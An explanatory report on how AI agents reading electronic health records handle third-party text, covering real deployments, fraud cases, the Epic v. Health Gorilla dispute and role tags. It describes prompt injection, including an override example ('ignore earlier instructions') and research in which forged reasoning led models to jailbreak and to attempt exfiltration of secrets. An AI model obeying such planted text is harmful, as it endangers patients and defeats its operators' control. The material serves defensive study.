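# Trust boundaries for third-party text in the records AI agents read

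## What does an agent read when it opens a patient's record?

An electronic health record is a hospital's or clinic's running file on a patient. Doctors, nurses, patients, other clinics and insurers write in it, and increasingly software does too. It is an example of a record store, a database whose entries come from several authors and are read together by people or programs. Hospitals now let AI agents read these records. An agent is a language model that reads data and acts through software tools, for example by drafting a reply to a patient or preparing a prescription for a doctor to sign.

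A doctor who opens a patient's record knows, mostly without thinking, that a colleague's note and a patient's message should be trusted in different ways. The agent receives both as text in a single input. Some of that text may be wrong, out of date or forged, and someone may have written part of it to steer the agent. This becomes dangerous at the trust boundary, the point where text from a less trusted author reaches a process that can act with more authority than that author has. For example, an agent is working at that boundary when it reads a message from a patient, who cannot write a prescription, and then prepares one.

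### Who writes what

The organisation's own staff write only part of a record. The rest is third-party text, and it arrives by several routes.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What may appear nowhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician notes | The clinic's doctors, nurses and pharmacists, often starting from a software draft | The clinic's own findings, plans and doses |
| Portal messages | The patient, or a relative using the patient's account | New symptoms, side effects, what the patient really takes |
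| Intake forms | The patient or a relative, sometimes with a receptionist's help | Allergies, family history, medicines from the supermarket shelf |
| Scanned referral letters | Specialists and other practices, by post or fax | A specialist's opinion or change of treatment |
| Other outside records | Hospitals, clinics and laboratories elsewhere, by upload or electronic exchange | Test results, diagnoses, discharge medicines |
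| Insurer letters | Insurers' staff and insurers' software | Refusals, the reasons for them, which drugs the plan covers |
| Software output | Programs that the clinic or a vendor runs | Alerts, summaries, draft notes and letters |

A login identifies the account that sent a message, but someone other than the account holder may have typed it. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) describes a closed test environment that a Johns Hopkins University team loaded with 6,941 portal messages from 497 older patients. The team chose a set in which caregivers had written some of the messages. For one task, the language model GPT-4.1 had to label the author of each message as patient, care partner or ambiguous. It sometimes attributed a patient's message to a care partner when the patient had mentioned a spouse or another family member. The team gave no error rate, so it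 is unclear how common this mistake is.

It can also be unclear who wrote a clinician's note. At BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis, a tool called Abridge records the visit, with the patient's permission, and drafts the note for the doctor to edit. WashU IT cites Abridge's own figure that about 85% of the draft remains after editing. A program therefore wrote most of the words in such a note, based partly on what the patient said, but the whole note appears under the doctor's name.

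Health organisations receive large numbers of outside records. Epic, the largest American vendor of health record software, counted 9 billion records exchanged in a year among the organisations that use its system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Four health systems also now run prior authorisation checks (whether an insurer will approve a treatment in advance) inside the record, in a scheme that Epic set up with the insurers UnitedHealthcare, Network Health and Aetna.

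Provenance is the history of a piece of text: who wrote it, who passed it on and what anyone did to it. An entry may include part of that history in an authorship label, which is machine-readable data about who asserted the content. Part of the history disappears when clinicians copy text from one note into the next.

### What agents do with the record in late 2026

Agents that open patient records mostly summarise, draft and queue items for a clinician to approve. Fierce Healthcare reports that Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians, writes chart summaries at more than 300 organisations. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) describes a newer Epic product, Ergo Visit, which compiles material from the record and other sources for an outpatient appointment. Epic announced that four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana were the first to use it, on August 3, 2026.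 Before the visit, a chatbot called Emmie talks with the patient, and the two programs then produce a list of possible topics for the physician. What the patient typed at home therefore reaches the physician as an agenda, after two programs have processed it.

Art also drafts replies to patients at BJC and Washington University, where clinicians receive more than 5 million portal messages a year. It reads the incoming message, looks up relevant parts of the record and writes a draft, which a member of the care team must review, edit or discard before anything is sent. In Houston, Memorial Hermann (2026) uses Art to draft notes to patients about laboratory and imaging results for clinicians to edit.

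Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) reports that the charting version of Art drafts the visit note and queues up orders from the conversation. Queuing orders is the more consequential step. Epic also reports that staff at one customer, Summit Health, accept 92% of the AI's prior authorisation responses without edits. Epic presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the drafts were good or the staff approved them hastily. That matters because a clinician's approval is the main safeguard in nearly all of these deployments.

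In the opinion piece *Prompt injection attacks*, Richard Armitage (2025), a British GP, writes about agents in general practice that process incoming letters, analyse test results and carry out routine medication reviews. He imagines one that reads a letter, arranges the tests it calls for and books the appointment, all on the basis of text written by an outsider.

Agents are also gaining access to more systems. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic released a feature that lets its agents fetch information from other companies' applications and perform tasks in them. Amazon's agent for patients handles appointments and prescription refills and connects to Epic, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). It is uncertain how many organisations use agents.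 *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a security company with an interest in the result.

Utah has gone furthest towards letting software act alone. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state officials waived the laws that keep AI programs from handling prescriptions so that the company Doctronic could renew them with AI. The patient picks from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who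 renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the system received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026 and that fewer than 600 were completed by AI.

### The fourteen tools of PhysicianBench

A research benchmark lists what an agent can do inside a record more exactly than a press release does. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each task has its own server, which holds one de-identified patient record in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that represents health data as typed, linked entries and that commercial record systems also support.

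Nine of the agent's tools search the record and return the patient's details, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, documents such as clinical notes, and existing requests for tests or referrals. Four others create medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages. The last tool writes a file, typically the agent's assessment or plan.

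The agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and picks a tool. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as a message from the tool. Then the model receives the whole history again and picks its next step. It does this 27 times per task on average. If a result is longer than 10,000 characters, the program cuts it off and adds a hint to narrow the search. By the end, the history contains laboratory values, other people's notes and the model's own earlier remarks, one after another.

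Very little in this design concerns authorship. The main filters for documents are patient, encounter, date, category and type, and there is no filter for author. The standing instructions tell the model to base its reasoning on "the actual patient data retrieved" without mentioning who supplied it. The main fields for a medication order are patient, drug, dose and frequency, so an agent can enter a dose without recording where it found the number. Liu and colleagues set out to build a benchmark of clinical skill, so none of this is a fault, but it shows how easily a capable agent can work without considering who wrote the records.

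In one of the published runs, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency (her adrenal glands make too little hormone) had sent a portal message about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. No search tool fetches portal messages, so the agent read her complaint as a paraphrase inside the doctor's request, in the same block of text as the doctor's own instructions. Although nobody had planted anything in the record, the model, Claude Opus 4.6, mistook the type of her disease and recommended a drug she should not have been given. It also included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created the order.

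The best model in the study, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks. The study tested models from spring 2026, so the score is a poor guide to how newer models would perform. The tools will go out of date more slowly because they follow the interface that record vendors already offer.

### Why the agent cannot skip what outsiders wrote

An agent needs information that the clinic's own staff didn't write. Patients describe their own symptoms, an allergy is often recorded only on the intake form the patient filled out, and the result of last week's blood test may come from a hospital across town. Showing the agent only what staff have written would leave out this information, which it needs for routine care even when there is no attacker.

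In Epic's survey of its own customers, 68% of users said that visit summaries which included notes from other organisations had shown them patient information they would not otherwise have found. This vendor survey recorded users' impressions and doesn't establish whether the information was correct. Still, the result fits what doctors describe. According to Nonalgorithmic, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed.

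The Utah pilot suggests how an agent works without the patient's record. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that no public materials show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The company's safety rules send hard cases to a clinician, but, as the researchers wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders can't be misled by false statements in their text, but it also misses any new information they provide.

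### Text that steers the agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies text that a language model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, separate two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile request into the system, for instance an order to ignore earlier instructions and list every patient with HIV. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places hostile text in something the model will read as it works, such as a web page or an email, without using the system directly. The person using the model may never see that text. Greshake and colleagues first described this form in 2023 and showed that it worked against applications that read web content and email. Goh and colleagues point out that imported notes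 and outside documents could carry such text into a health record, but they cite no case of this happening.

Instructions in a health record are often proper. Patients write to ask for things, and a referring doctor's letter may include a request to repeat a blood test in two weeks. A filter that removed every request from third-party text would remove much of what makes it worth reading. Whether a request is proper depends on whether its author is entitled to make it.

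Planted text is any text that someone puts into the record to change what the agent says or does. It can do harm without containing an instruction, for example by misstating a dose.

### A warfarin refill

Warfarin is a blood thinner taken to prevent clots. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so clinicians use regular blood tests to set the dose.

Suppose a patient on warfarin messages the clinic through the portal to ask for a refill and mentions that a cardiologist has raised the daily dose to 7.5 mg. The dose in the clinic's own note is 5 mg. The record also contains a scanned letter and a summary from an outside hospital, either of which might confirm the change, contradict it or be irrelevant. The clinic's agent has to summarise the chart for the doctor, draft a reply to the patient and prepare the refill.

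The message could be true, mistaken or planted, and its wording could be the same in each case. Cardiologists do change doses, and their letters can take days to arrive, so it may be true. It may be mistaken if the cardiologist ordered the higher dose for only a few days, or if a daughter who manages her father's account misheard him. It may also have been planted by someone who has got hold of the patient's password, or by a patient who wants more tablets than the doctor would allow.

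Each of the agent's jobs can go wrong in its own way. If the summary gives the dose as 7.5 mg and leaves out "according to the patient", the doctor reads a claim as a fact. A reply that repeats the number implies that the clinic agrees with it. An error in the refill does the most direct harm, because it affects the tablets the patient receives. The results of these jobs can also be inconsistent, as in the PhysicianBench run where the plan contained a referral that the agent never ordered.

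Believing the message and ignoring it both risk a wrong dose, so the agent can't decide by caution alone. If the agent believes the message and it is false, the patient takes 50% more than the clinic intended. If the agent ignores it and it is true, the patient takes a third less than the cardiologist ordered. The patient is entitled to ask for a refill and knows best which tablets they take each morning, but the authority to set the dose belongs to the cardiologist, who did not write the message.

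## Have outsiders put false documents into health records?

The scanned letter in the warfarin patient's record might settle which dose is right, if it is genuine. American prosecutors have charged hundreds of people over false medical paperwork, but most of the alleged schemes targeted insurers, and the false papers may not have reached any patient's chart. The closest case involving health records is Epic v. Health Gorilla, a lawsuit alleging that companies posing as clinics sent worthless documents into the networks hospitals use to share records. The defendants' reported admissions don't cover those documents, and neither does any reported ruling.

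### Three ways a letter can be false

A false document may come from someone other than its stated author, contain untrue statements, or describe a different patient. A clinic needs to know which of these to look for, because a check that catches one can miss another. The table gives an example of each, using the cardiologist's letter.

| What is false | How it could happen | A check that would miss it | A check that could expose it |
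|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Someone types the letter on a copied letterhead, or invents the whole practice | Reading the letter for medical sense | Phoning the cardiologist on a number the clinic already had |
| The content | The cardiologist signs an order without ever seeing the patient | Phoning the cardiologist, who confirms the signature | Asking the patient about the visit, or comparing the order with recent blood tests |
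| The patient | Another man attended under this patient's name, and the cardiologist wrote an accurate letter about him | Phoning the cardiologist, who confirms the visit and the dose | Asking the patient whether he went |

The last row describes medical identity theft, in which someone uses another person's details to obtain care or goods. A letter about that care may be entirely accurate about the person who received it, but it becomes dangerous when a clinic files it under the name of the person whose details were used.

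A digital signature proves cryptographically who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would expose the forged letterhead. It would not help with an order signed sight unseen or a letter about an impostor, because the cardiologist really issued both.

### What prosecutors have charged

The Justice Department announces many of its health care fraud charges together once a year, in what it calls a takedown. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes the June 30, 2025 takedown. The defendants included 96 doctors, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and other licensed professionals, and the alleged schemes involved more than $14.6 billion in intended losses. The release states that all defendants are legally presumed innocent.

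Prosecutors in Illinois charged five people, two of them owners and executives of marketing organisations in Pakistan, with using AI to create fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The defendants allegedly sold the patients' details to laboratories and medical equipment suppliers, which used them to bill Medicare for things the patients had not asked for, did not need or never received. Mintz (2025), a law firm, says the defendants sold the recordings too. The claims came to about $703 million, of which Medicare and private Medicare plans paid about $418 million. The government had seized about $44.7 million when it announced the charges.

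The recordings misrepresent who was speaking, because the voice did not belong to anyone who had consented. They are also the only false evidence in the 2025 announcement that AI allegedly produced. CMS does not say how many recordings there were or how convincing they were. But if a clinic transcribed one, the transcript would look like any other record of what a patient said on the phone.

In a smaller case in Tennessee, prosecutors charged three people, including business owners and a pharmacist, with billing a federal compensation fund $28.7 million for medicines for injured postal workers. They allege that no licensed practitioner had prescribed the medicines and that the defendants mostly did not dispense them as claimed. Checking the sender's identity would not have caught false claims like those alleged, because they came from a real business with a pharmacist. If the same false entries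 reached a medication list, a doctor could conclude that a patient was taking a drug the patient had never received.

The same announcement covered 49 defendants in telemedicine and genetic testing cases involving more than $1.17 billion in allegedly fraudulent claims. In a $46 million case in Florida, prosecutors say deceptive telemarketing to Medicare patients was followed by claims for equipment and genetic tests. Remote care makes it easier for a clinician to sign an order for someone they have never examined, but the short account of the Florida case omits who signed the orders and whether anyone examined the patients.

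In the largest case, Operation Gold Rush, an organisation used foreign straw owners to buy dozens of American medical supply companies, according to CMS. It then billed Medicare $10.6 billion for urinary catheters and other equipment in the names of more than a million people, whose identities and medical information it had stolen. Prosecutors charged 19 people and had arrested 12 by the time of the announcement, including four in Estonia. Investigators stopped all but about $41 million of the $4.45 billion that Medicare was about to pay. Private insurers that supplement Medicare paid about $900 million.

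Gold Rush is an imperfect example of a genuine document about the wrong patient. In classic medical identity theft, an impostor receives the treatment, so the paperwork accurately describes the impostor's care. In Gold Rush, the claims themselves were allegedly fraudulent as well. The effect on the victim is similar, because an official file now links a real person to a condition they may not have, such as the bladder problem implied by a claim for urinary catheters.

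In all of these cases, the false documents went to the payer. A bill sent to Medicare does not by itself change the notes at the patient's clinic, so the charges are weak evidence about clinical records. They are better evidence that people with enough to gain will produce false medical documents, allegedly by the million, under real patients' names and through real companies.

The Justice Department's data analysts found Gold Rush by detecting anomalous billing across many claims. An agent that opens one patient's record sees only that patient's documents, and a single catheter claim for an 80-year-old looks ordinary, so even a careful agent would have had little reason to doubt it.

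The 2026 takedown had more defendants than the 2025 one, 455, but less alleged fraud, just over $6.5 billion. Without Gold Rush, however, the 2025 total falls to about $4 billion. *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), includes a Florida announcement of June 25, 2026. Prosecutors in Florida charged 12 people over more than $4 billion in claims for equipment, skin substitutes, laboratory tests and mental health services, which they allege were medically unnecessary, obtained through kickbacks or never provided.

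Patients also have reasons to alter letters, such as wanting a sick note or a stronger painkiller. The Justice Department cases provide almost no evidence about whether patients do this, because they concern large sums billed to insurers. A patient who changes one number on a referral letter before uploading it would be unlikely to appear in a federal takedown.

### How a company joins an exchange network

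A receptionist who doubts a paper letter can phone the practice that sent it. Hospitals exchange too many electronic records to check each one this way, so they rely on the rules of the networks that carry them. The two relevant American networks are Carequality, which private organisations created, and TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement). Congress created TEFCA through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the federal government operates it.

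Neither network vets every clinic itself. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) explains that contracts govern access and bind both the companies that connect others to the network, called implementers, and the organisations they connect. Epic is an implementer, as is Health Gorilla, which gathers records from clinics, laboratories and pharmacies into a single profile of each patient.

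An organisation that wants access applies to an implementer, which is supposed to check that the organisation is what it claims to be and to keep monitoring it. Once the network's directory lists the organisation, it can request a patient's records and state that the purpose is treatment. Health API Guy, a newsletter on health data, explains in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that other members must answer such requests automatically and in real time. It describes the system as "trust-based", which is apt because a hospital's software can't delay an emergency department's request while someone checks that the department is real.

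Whoever requests a health record states the purpose of the request. Mosaic's *Website Substitute Notice*, a care provider's notice to patients about possible misuse of their records, reports Epic's account that every organisation connected through Health Gorilla had claimed treatment as its purpose. A hospital that later investigates a request may be unable to tell whether the stated purpose was true. Michigan Medicine told patients that, for some requests, it could not confirm any reason related to treatment.

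Membership therefore shows that an implementer accepted an organisation and that the organisation agreed to the rules. This is useful to know, and probably a good sign for most members. But a shell company that sends pages of filler can be a listed member, as can a large hospital that sends discharge summaries. Membership doesn't show that the organisation has ever treated the patient, that a clinician wrote a particular document, or that the document is accurate or describes the right person.

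### What Epic alleges

On January 13, 2026, Epic sued Health Gorilla and some of its customers in federal court in California. The other plaintiffs were the health technology provider OCHIN and three health systems: Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health Care. Their claims include fraud, aiding and abetting fraud, breach of contract and violation of the federal law against computer misuse.

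The complaint alleges that companies posing as health care providers took nearly 300,000 patient records from organisations that use Epic. The companies said they needed the records for treatment but, according to the plaintiffs, marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. Epic (2026) adds that an unknown number of records came from organisations that use other software and from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

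According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies hid behind shell entities, made-up websites and fake National Provider Identifiers, the numbers that identify American clinicians and clinics. When someone caught them, they allegedly formed new companies and carried on. The plaintiffs also allege that Health Gorilla let them in and kept them connected despite clear warning signs.

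The complaint's most detailed example is RavillaMed, a company that offers to manage chronic illness. Its website had stock photographs, general statements about health care and little about how it treated anyone. In August 2025 it allegedly obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers, and another 10,000 in October. It sent far fewer back. Epic argues that a real provider would write its own notes and share them, so this pattern suggests that RavillaMed wasn't treating the patients.

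That suspicion is reasonable, but the traffic alone doesn't prove it. A new care management company with a large intake of patients would also fetch much more than it sent, at least in its first months. RavillaMed's owner, Avinash Ravilla, had denied having any business arrangement with LlamaLab, another defendant, in a purportedly sworn statement. According to the complaint, he is married to LlamaLab's director of patient records and automation. A marriage doesn't prove a business arrangement, but an implementer vetting both companies might have wanted to know about it.

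The allegation most relevant to health records is that the companies inserted clinically useless documents to make it look as if they were treating patients. The motive is plausible because a member that only takes records stands out, and sending documents back makes its traffic look more normal.

Accounts of the complaint differ on where the documents ended up. TechTarget describes the companies as injecting them into the exchange frameworks, while *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, a case summary from Sequoia Project, a non-profit that works on health data exchange, describes them as inserting junk data into records. The difference matters because any doctor or agent who opens a chart can see a document in it, while a document available through a network may go unread until another clinic's software fetches it. Neither account gives the number of documents or identifies a patient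 whose care they affected.

"Clinically useless" is also the plaintiffs' description. If it is right, the documents contained no false dose or allergy, and the main harm to a reader would be clutter. But a care management note from a company that never treated the patient could still mislead by implying that somebody is looking after their diabetes. An agent summarising the record might report this to the doctor, who might then decide that the patient needs less follow-up.

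### How Health Gorilla answers

Health Gorilla's chief executive, Bob Watson, said in a January 27 statement (Health Gorilla, 2026) that the company "categorically" rejected the allegations and had long followed the law and the industry's rules. He also said that the company suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and opened an investigation.

In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the lawsuit relied on facts it had voluntarily shared to help Epic investigate certain members. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* reports that the company also called the matter a governance dispute that the parties should have resolved through the process in their contracts. RavillaMed also filed a motion to dismiss.

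Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using the courts to deter competitors. The two companies compete as implementers, and Epic has a commercial interest in how the networks treat its rivals, which is a reason to treat the complaint as one side's case. The allegations may still be true, and one defendant soon conceded a large part of them.

### What GuardDog and SelfRx have said

In March 2026, GuardDog Telehealth, a Health Gorilla customer, agreed to a stipulated judgment, whose terms the parties write together and ask a judge to approve. In it, GuardDog stated that it had meant to provide chronic care management and remote monitoring but that this "did not happen". Its business had always been to request medical records, review and summarise them, and pass them to law firms. Its predecessor had supplied law firms in the same way from 2022 to 2024.

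GuardDog did not admit to knowing this was wrong. It said it had believed both that Carequality's rules allowed the practice and that Health Gorilla knew about it. According to Health API Guy, GuardDog also said that another defendant, Unit 387, and a person named Meredith Manak had told it the practice was permissible. Health Gorilla called the judgment "incomplete at best and misleading at worst" and pointed out that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about any use other than treatment.

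Days later the two companies issued a joint press release that is hard to reconcile with the judgment. Justine Hanna, a co-owner of GuardDog, said that the patients had authorised the requests and that GuardDog had always told Health Gorilla that "our services were for treatment purposes and they were". The companies also published a 2025 marketing case study to support this, and Health Gorilla said GuardDog had made the same claims in 21 recorded meetings.

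GuardDog said in a court filing that it did not deliver the care it had planned, but said in a press release that its services were for treatment. The court filing deserves more weight because GuardDog accepted a permanent ban based on it. The press release still helps explain how vetting can fail. If GuardDog described itself as a treatment provider in 21 meetings, Health Gorilla may have believed it.

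Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, reported on June 4 that Epic was dropping its claims against SelfRx, which also manages chronic conditions and trades as Myself.Health. Someone had used SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory to take more than 100,000 records. In a sworn declaration that Epic quotes, SelfRx's founder and chief executive said that the company had requested records for only 21 patients and added, "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records."

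The founder had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the statement at trial. If it is true, someone else was using the directory entry of a real company with a few real patients, and better vetting of SelfRx would not have solved that problem. Other hospitals' systems would have attributed all of those requests to SelfRx. A document sent through the same connection could have carried the same wrong name.

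GuardDog's reported admissions are about records that it requested and passed on, and the quoted parts of the SelfRx declaration are about records that someone took. None of these statements is about the inserted documents, and the claim that companies put useless documents into the exchange remains an allegation.

### What the courts have decided

The court granted the permanent injunction against GuardDog. It bars the company from requesting records through TEFCA or Carequality and required it to delete, within a week, the patient information it had obtained. GuardDog paid no damages and gave up its right to appeal. The judgment does not affect the claims against the other defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). Because both sides agreed to the terms, the court did not have to weigh evidence about what GuardDog had done,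 and GuardDog's admissions do not bind Health Gorilla.

Patients have also sued. On August 7, 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who decide whether similar cases should go to one court, assigned nine proposed class actions to Judge K. Michael Moore in southern Florida, where five were already pending. Some of the suits name Epic and hospitals as defendants and argue that these defendants should have protected the records better. The panel also said it intended to add Epic's own case, subject to any objection from the parties.

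The panel decided only where the cases should be heard, not whether the allegations were true. It treated Epic's lawsuit as still under way, so Health Gorilla's motion had not ended the case by then. The panel listed the questions the cases share: whether Health Gorilla knew what its customers intended, whether they obtained records improperly, where those records went and how people misused them. None of these questions mentions documents being added to health records. The litigation could therefore end in a verdict about taking records without any finding on whether someone added false ones.

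### Who the false documents were for

The motive in these cases is almost entirely money. Medicare pays for catheters, and a law firm can use a list of people with the right diagnosis. Tyler Giesting, a director at the consulting firm West Monroe, told TechTarget that health data is valuable to many parties that are more interested in profit than in care.

The false material was also meant for human institutions. The recordings of consent would satisfy anyone who asked whether a patient had agreed to a product. The useless documents, if they existed, had to make a company look like a clinic to the people who police the networks, and may have worked even if those people counted them without reading them. Nothing in the charges or the reported allegations suggests that anyone wrote text to steer an AI agent. Such attacks on AI systems have a separate history.

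GuardDog admitted that it never delivered the care it had planned, yet it was able to join a national exchange and draw records from it for law firms. This is still relevant to agents because the same networks carry documents from members to hospitals. The investigators in Gold Rush and the plaintiffs in the Epic case both relied on unusual volumes, namely billions of dollars in catheter claims and 27,000 records fetched by a company that returned few. Somebody who wanted an agent to read a wrong warfarin dose would need to send only one letter, which would barely change the totals.

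## Why does a language model lose track of who wrote a passage?

A receptionist who opens a letter with a wrong warfarin dose can look at the letterhead, postmark and signature to see who sent it. A language model receives the same letter as tokens, which are words or parts of words converted to numbers, in one long sequence with the doctor's request, the rest of the chart and the model's own earlier output. The model can identify the letter's writer only if that sequence contains clues and the model uses them.

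### Role tags

The program that runs a model inserts role tags into the sequence, which are special markers that show where each message starts and what kind of message it is. OpenAI (2025) documents five roles for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. System messages carry basic settings such as the date, developer messages carry the application builder's standing instructions, and user messages carry the request. Assistant messages contain what the model writes, including its private reasoning, which is labeled separately. Tool messages contain what a tool returns. When instructions conflict, the model should give the most weight to the system message and the least to the tool message.

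OpenAI's worked example, a question about the weather in San Francisco, follows the same loop as PhysicianBench's agent. The model writes a short thought that it needs the weather tool, then calls the tool. The tool's answer (sunny, 20 degrees) is only a few tokens away from the model's own reasoning, with only markers in between.

A role tag is much weaker than a file permission, which an operating system checks before it opens the file. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) explains that the same layers of a model process all of its input, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. The tag is just another part of that input. Developers train models to rank the roles, but a tag's effect on the output varies by model.

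### The whole chart arrives under one tag

In the gpt-oss layout, the warfarin patient's refill would look roughly like this.

| Text | Who wrote it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions for the agent | The clinic or its software vendor | Developer |
| Request to summarise the chart and prepare the refill | The doctor | User |
| Note giving the dose as 5 mg | The clinic's own doctor | Tool |
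| Scanned letter | Apparently the cardiologist | Tool |
| Summary from the outside hospital | Staff at that hospital | Tool |
| Portal message giving the dose as 7.5 mg | The patient, or someone using the account | Tool |
| Reasoning so far | The model | Assistant |

The agent has to weigh the note, the letter, the summary and the portal message against each other, and all four have the same role tag. A model that followed role tags perfectly would keep them separate from the doctor's request, but it couldn't tell from the tags whether a cardiologist or a stranger wrote the letter.

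OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave don't solve this. OpenAI's *Our Approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to settle conflicts between, for example, a developer and a user. The first version of the rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the model to assume that tool output contains untrusted data and to treat any instructions in it as information. That is a sensible precaution against a hostile web page, but in a chart it puts the clinic's own note on the same level as an anonymous upload. It also doesn't help the model choose between two doses, because a dose in a letter is already information, not an instruction.

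Tags can also give a text too much authority. In one PhysicianBench run, the doctor's request to the agent included a paraphrase of a patient's complaint. In the gpt-oss layout, that paraphrase would have had the same user tag as the doctor's orders.

A clinic could recover some of the missing information by building separate tools for portal messages, staff notes and outside documents. A tool message in this layout names the tool that produced it, so each kind of text would arrive with its own label. PhysicianBench's agent fetched all documents with a single tool. With that design, the author's name appears only in the text, if at all, and the model has to infer authorship from signatures, headings and writing style, all of which an outsider can imitate.

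### How to measure what a tag does inside a model

Role tags should at least separate the doctor's request from the contents of the chart. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep the two separate internally.

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the result into probabilities. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that would estimate, from a token's hidden state, which role the model had assigned to the token.

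To train a probe to detect tags, the researchers took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each passage once in each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), producing 1,250 sequences with the same words under every tag. They also balanced the position of the words, so the tag was the only thing the probe could learn. They couldn't use ordinary conversations because text under a user tag also tends to sound like a user, so a probe could learn the sound and ignore the tag.

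For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe then gives P(user | *h*), the probability that the token belongs to the user role. Ye and colleagues call this the token's "Userness", and they define similar scores for the other roles. They trained probes at each layer of the model and mostly report results from the middle layer.

### When the tag and the style disagree

The first trial used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, produced with the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probes gave the model's private reasoning an average reasoning score of 85%, and gave the user's questions and the model's answers 5% or less. The probes had never processed a conversation before, so this was a good sign that they worked.

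Ye and colleagues then deleted all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The tag made almost no difference when the wording pointed to another role.

They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time moving the users' messages into tool tags. A command hidden in a web page reaches an agent the same way, as text that sounds like a user but has a tool's tag.

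| Model | User score under the user tag | User score under the tool tag | Tool score under the tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the models had relied on the tag, the user scores under the tool tag would have been close to zero. A portal message asking for a refill also combines a person's request with a tool's tag. Ye and colleagues tested chat messages, not health records, so extending the result to portal messages is a reasonable guess.

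A passage's position also affects which role a model assigns it. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the sequence scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

### From confusion to obedience

To test whether probe scores have any bearing on what models do, Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning, ending with the conclusion that a forbidden request was allowed. They put it where an outsider could, either in a user message or in a web page that an agent had to summarise.

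The user-message test used 313 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the model supplied the harmful information. Plain requests and standard attacks succeeded 0–4% of the time on six OpenAI models. With forged reasoning, the average success rate was about 60%, with rates of 17–52% in the GPT-5 family and more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. In the agent test, 100 web pages contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone rarely worked, except on gpt-oss-20b, which tried to send the file in 26% of cases. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

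The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that gave absurd grounds, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's reasoning score for the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. In a finer test on gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out the clipped sentence structure alone cut success to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase cut it to 42%.

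This is the best evidence in the study that style causes the failure, because the argument stayed the same while the style changed. The green shirt result makes it unlikely that the rewrite made the text less persuasive in some other way.

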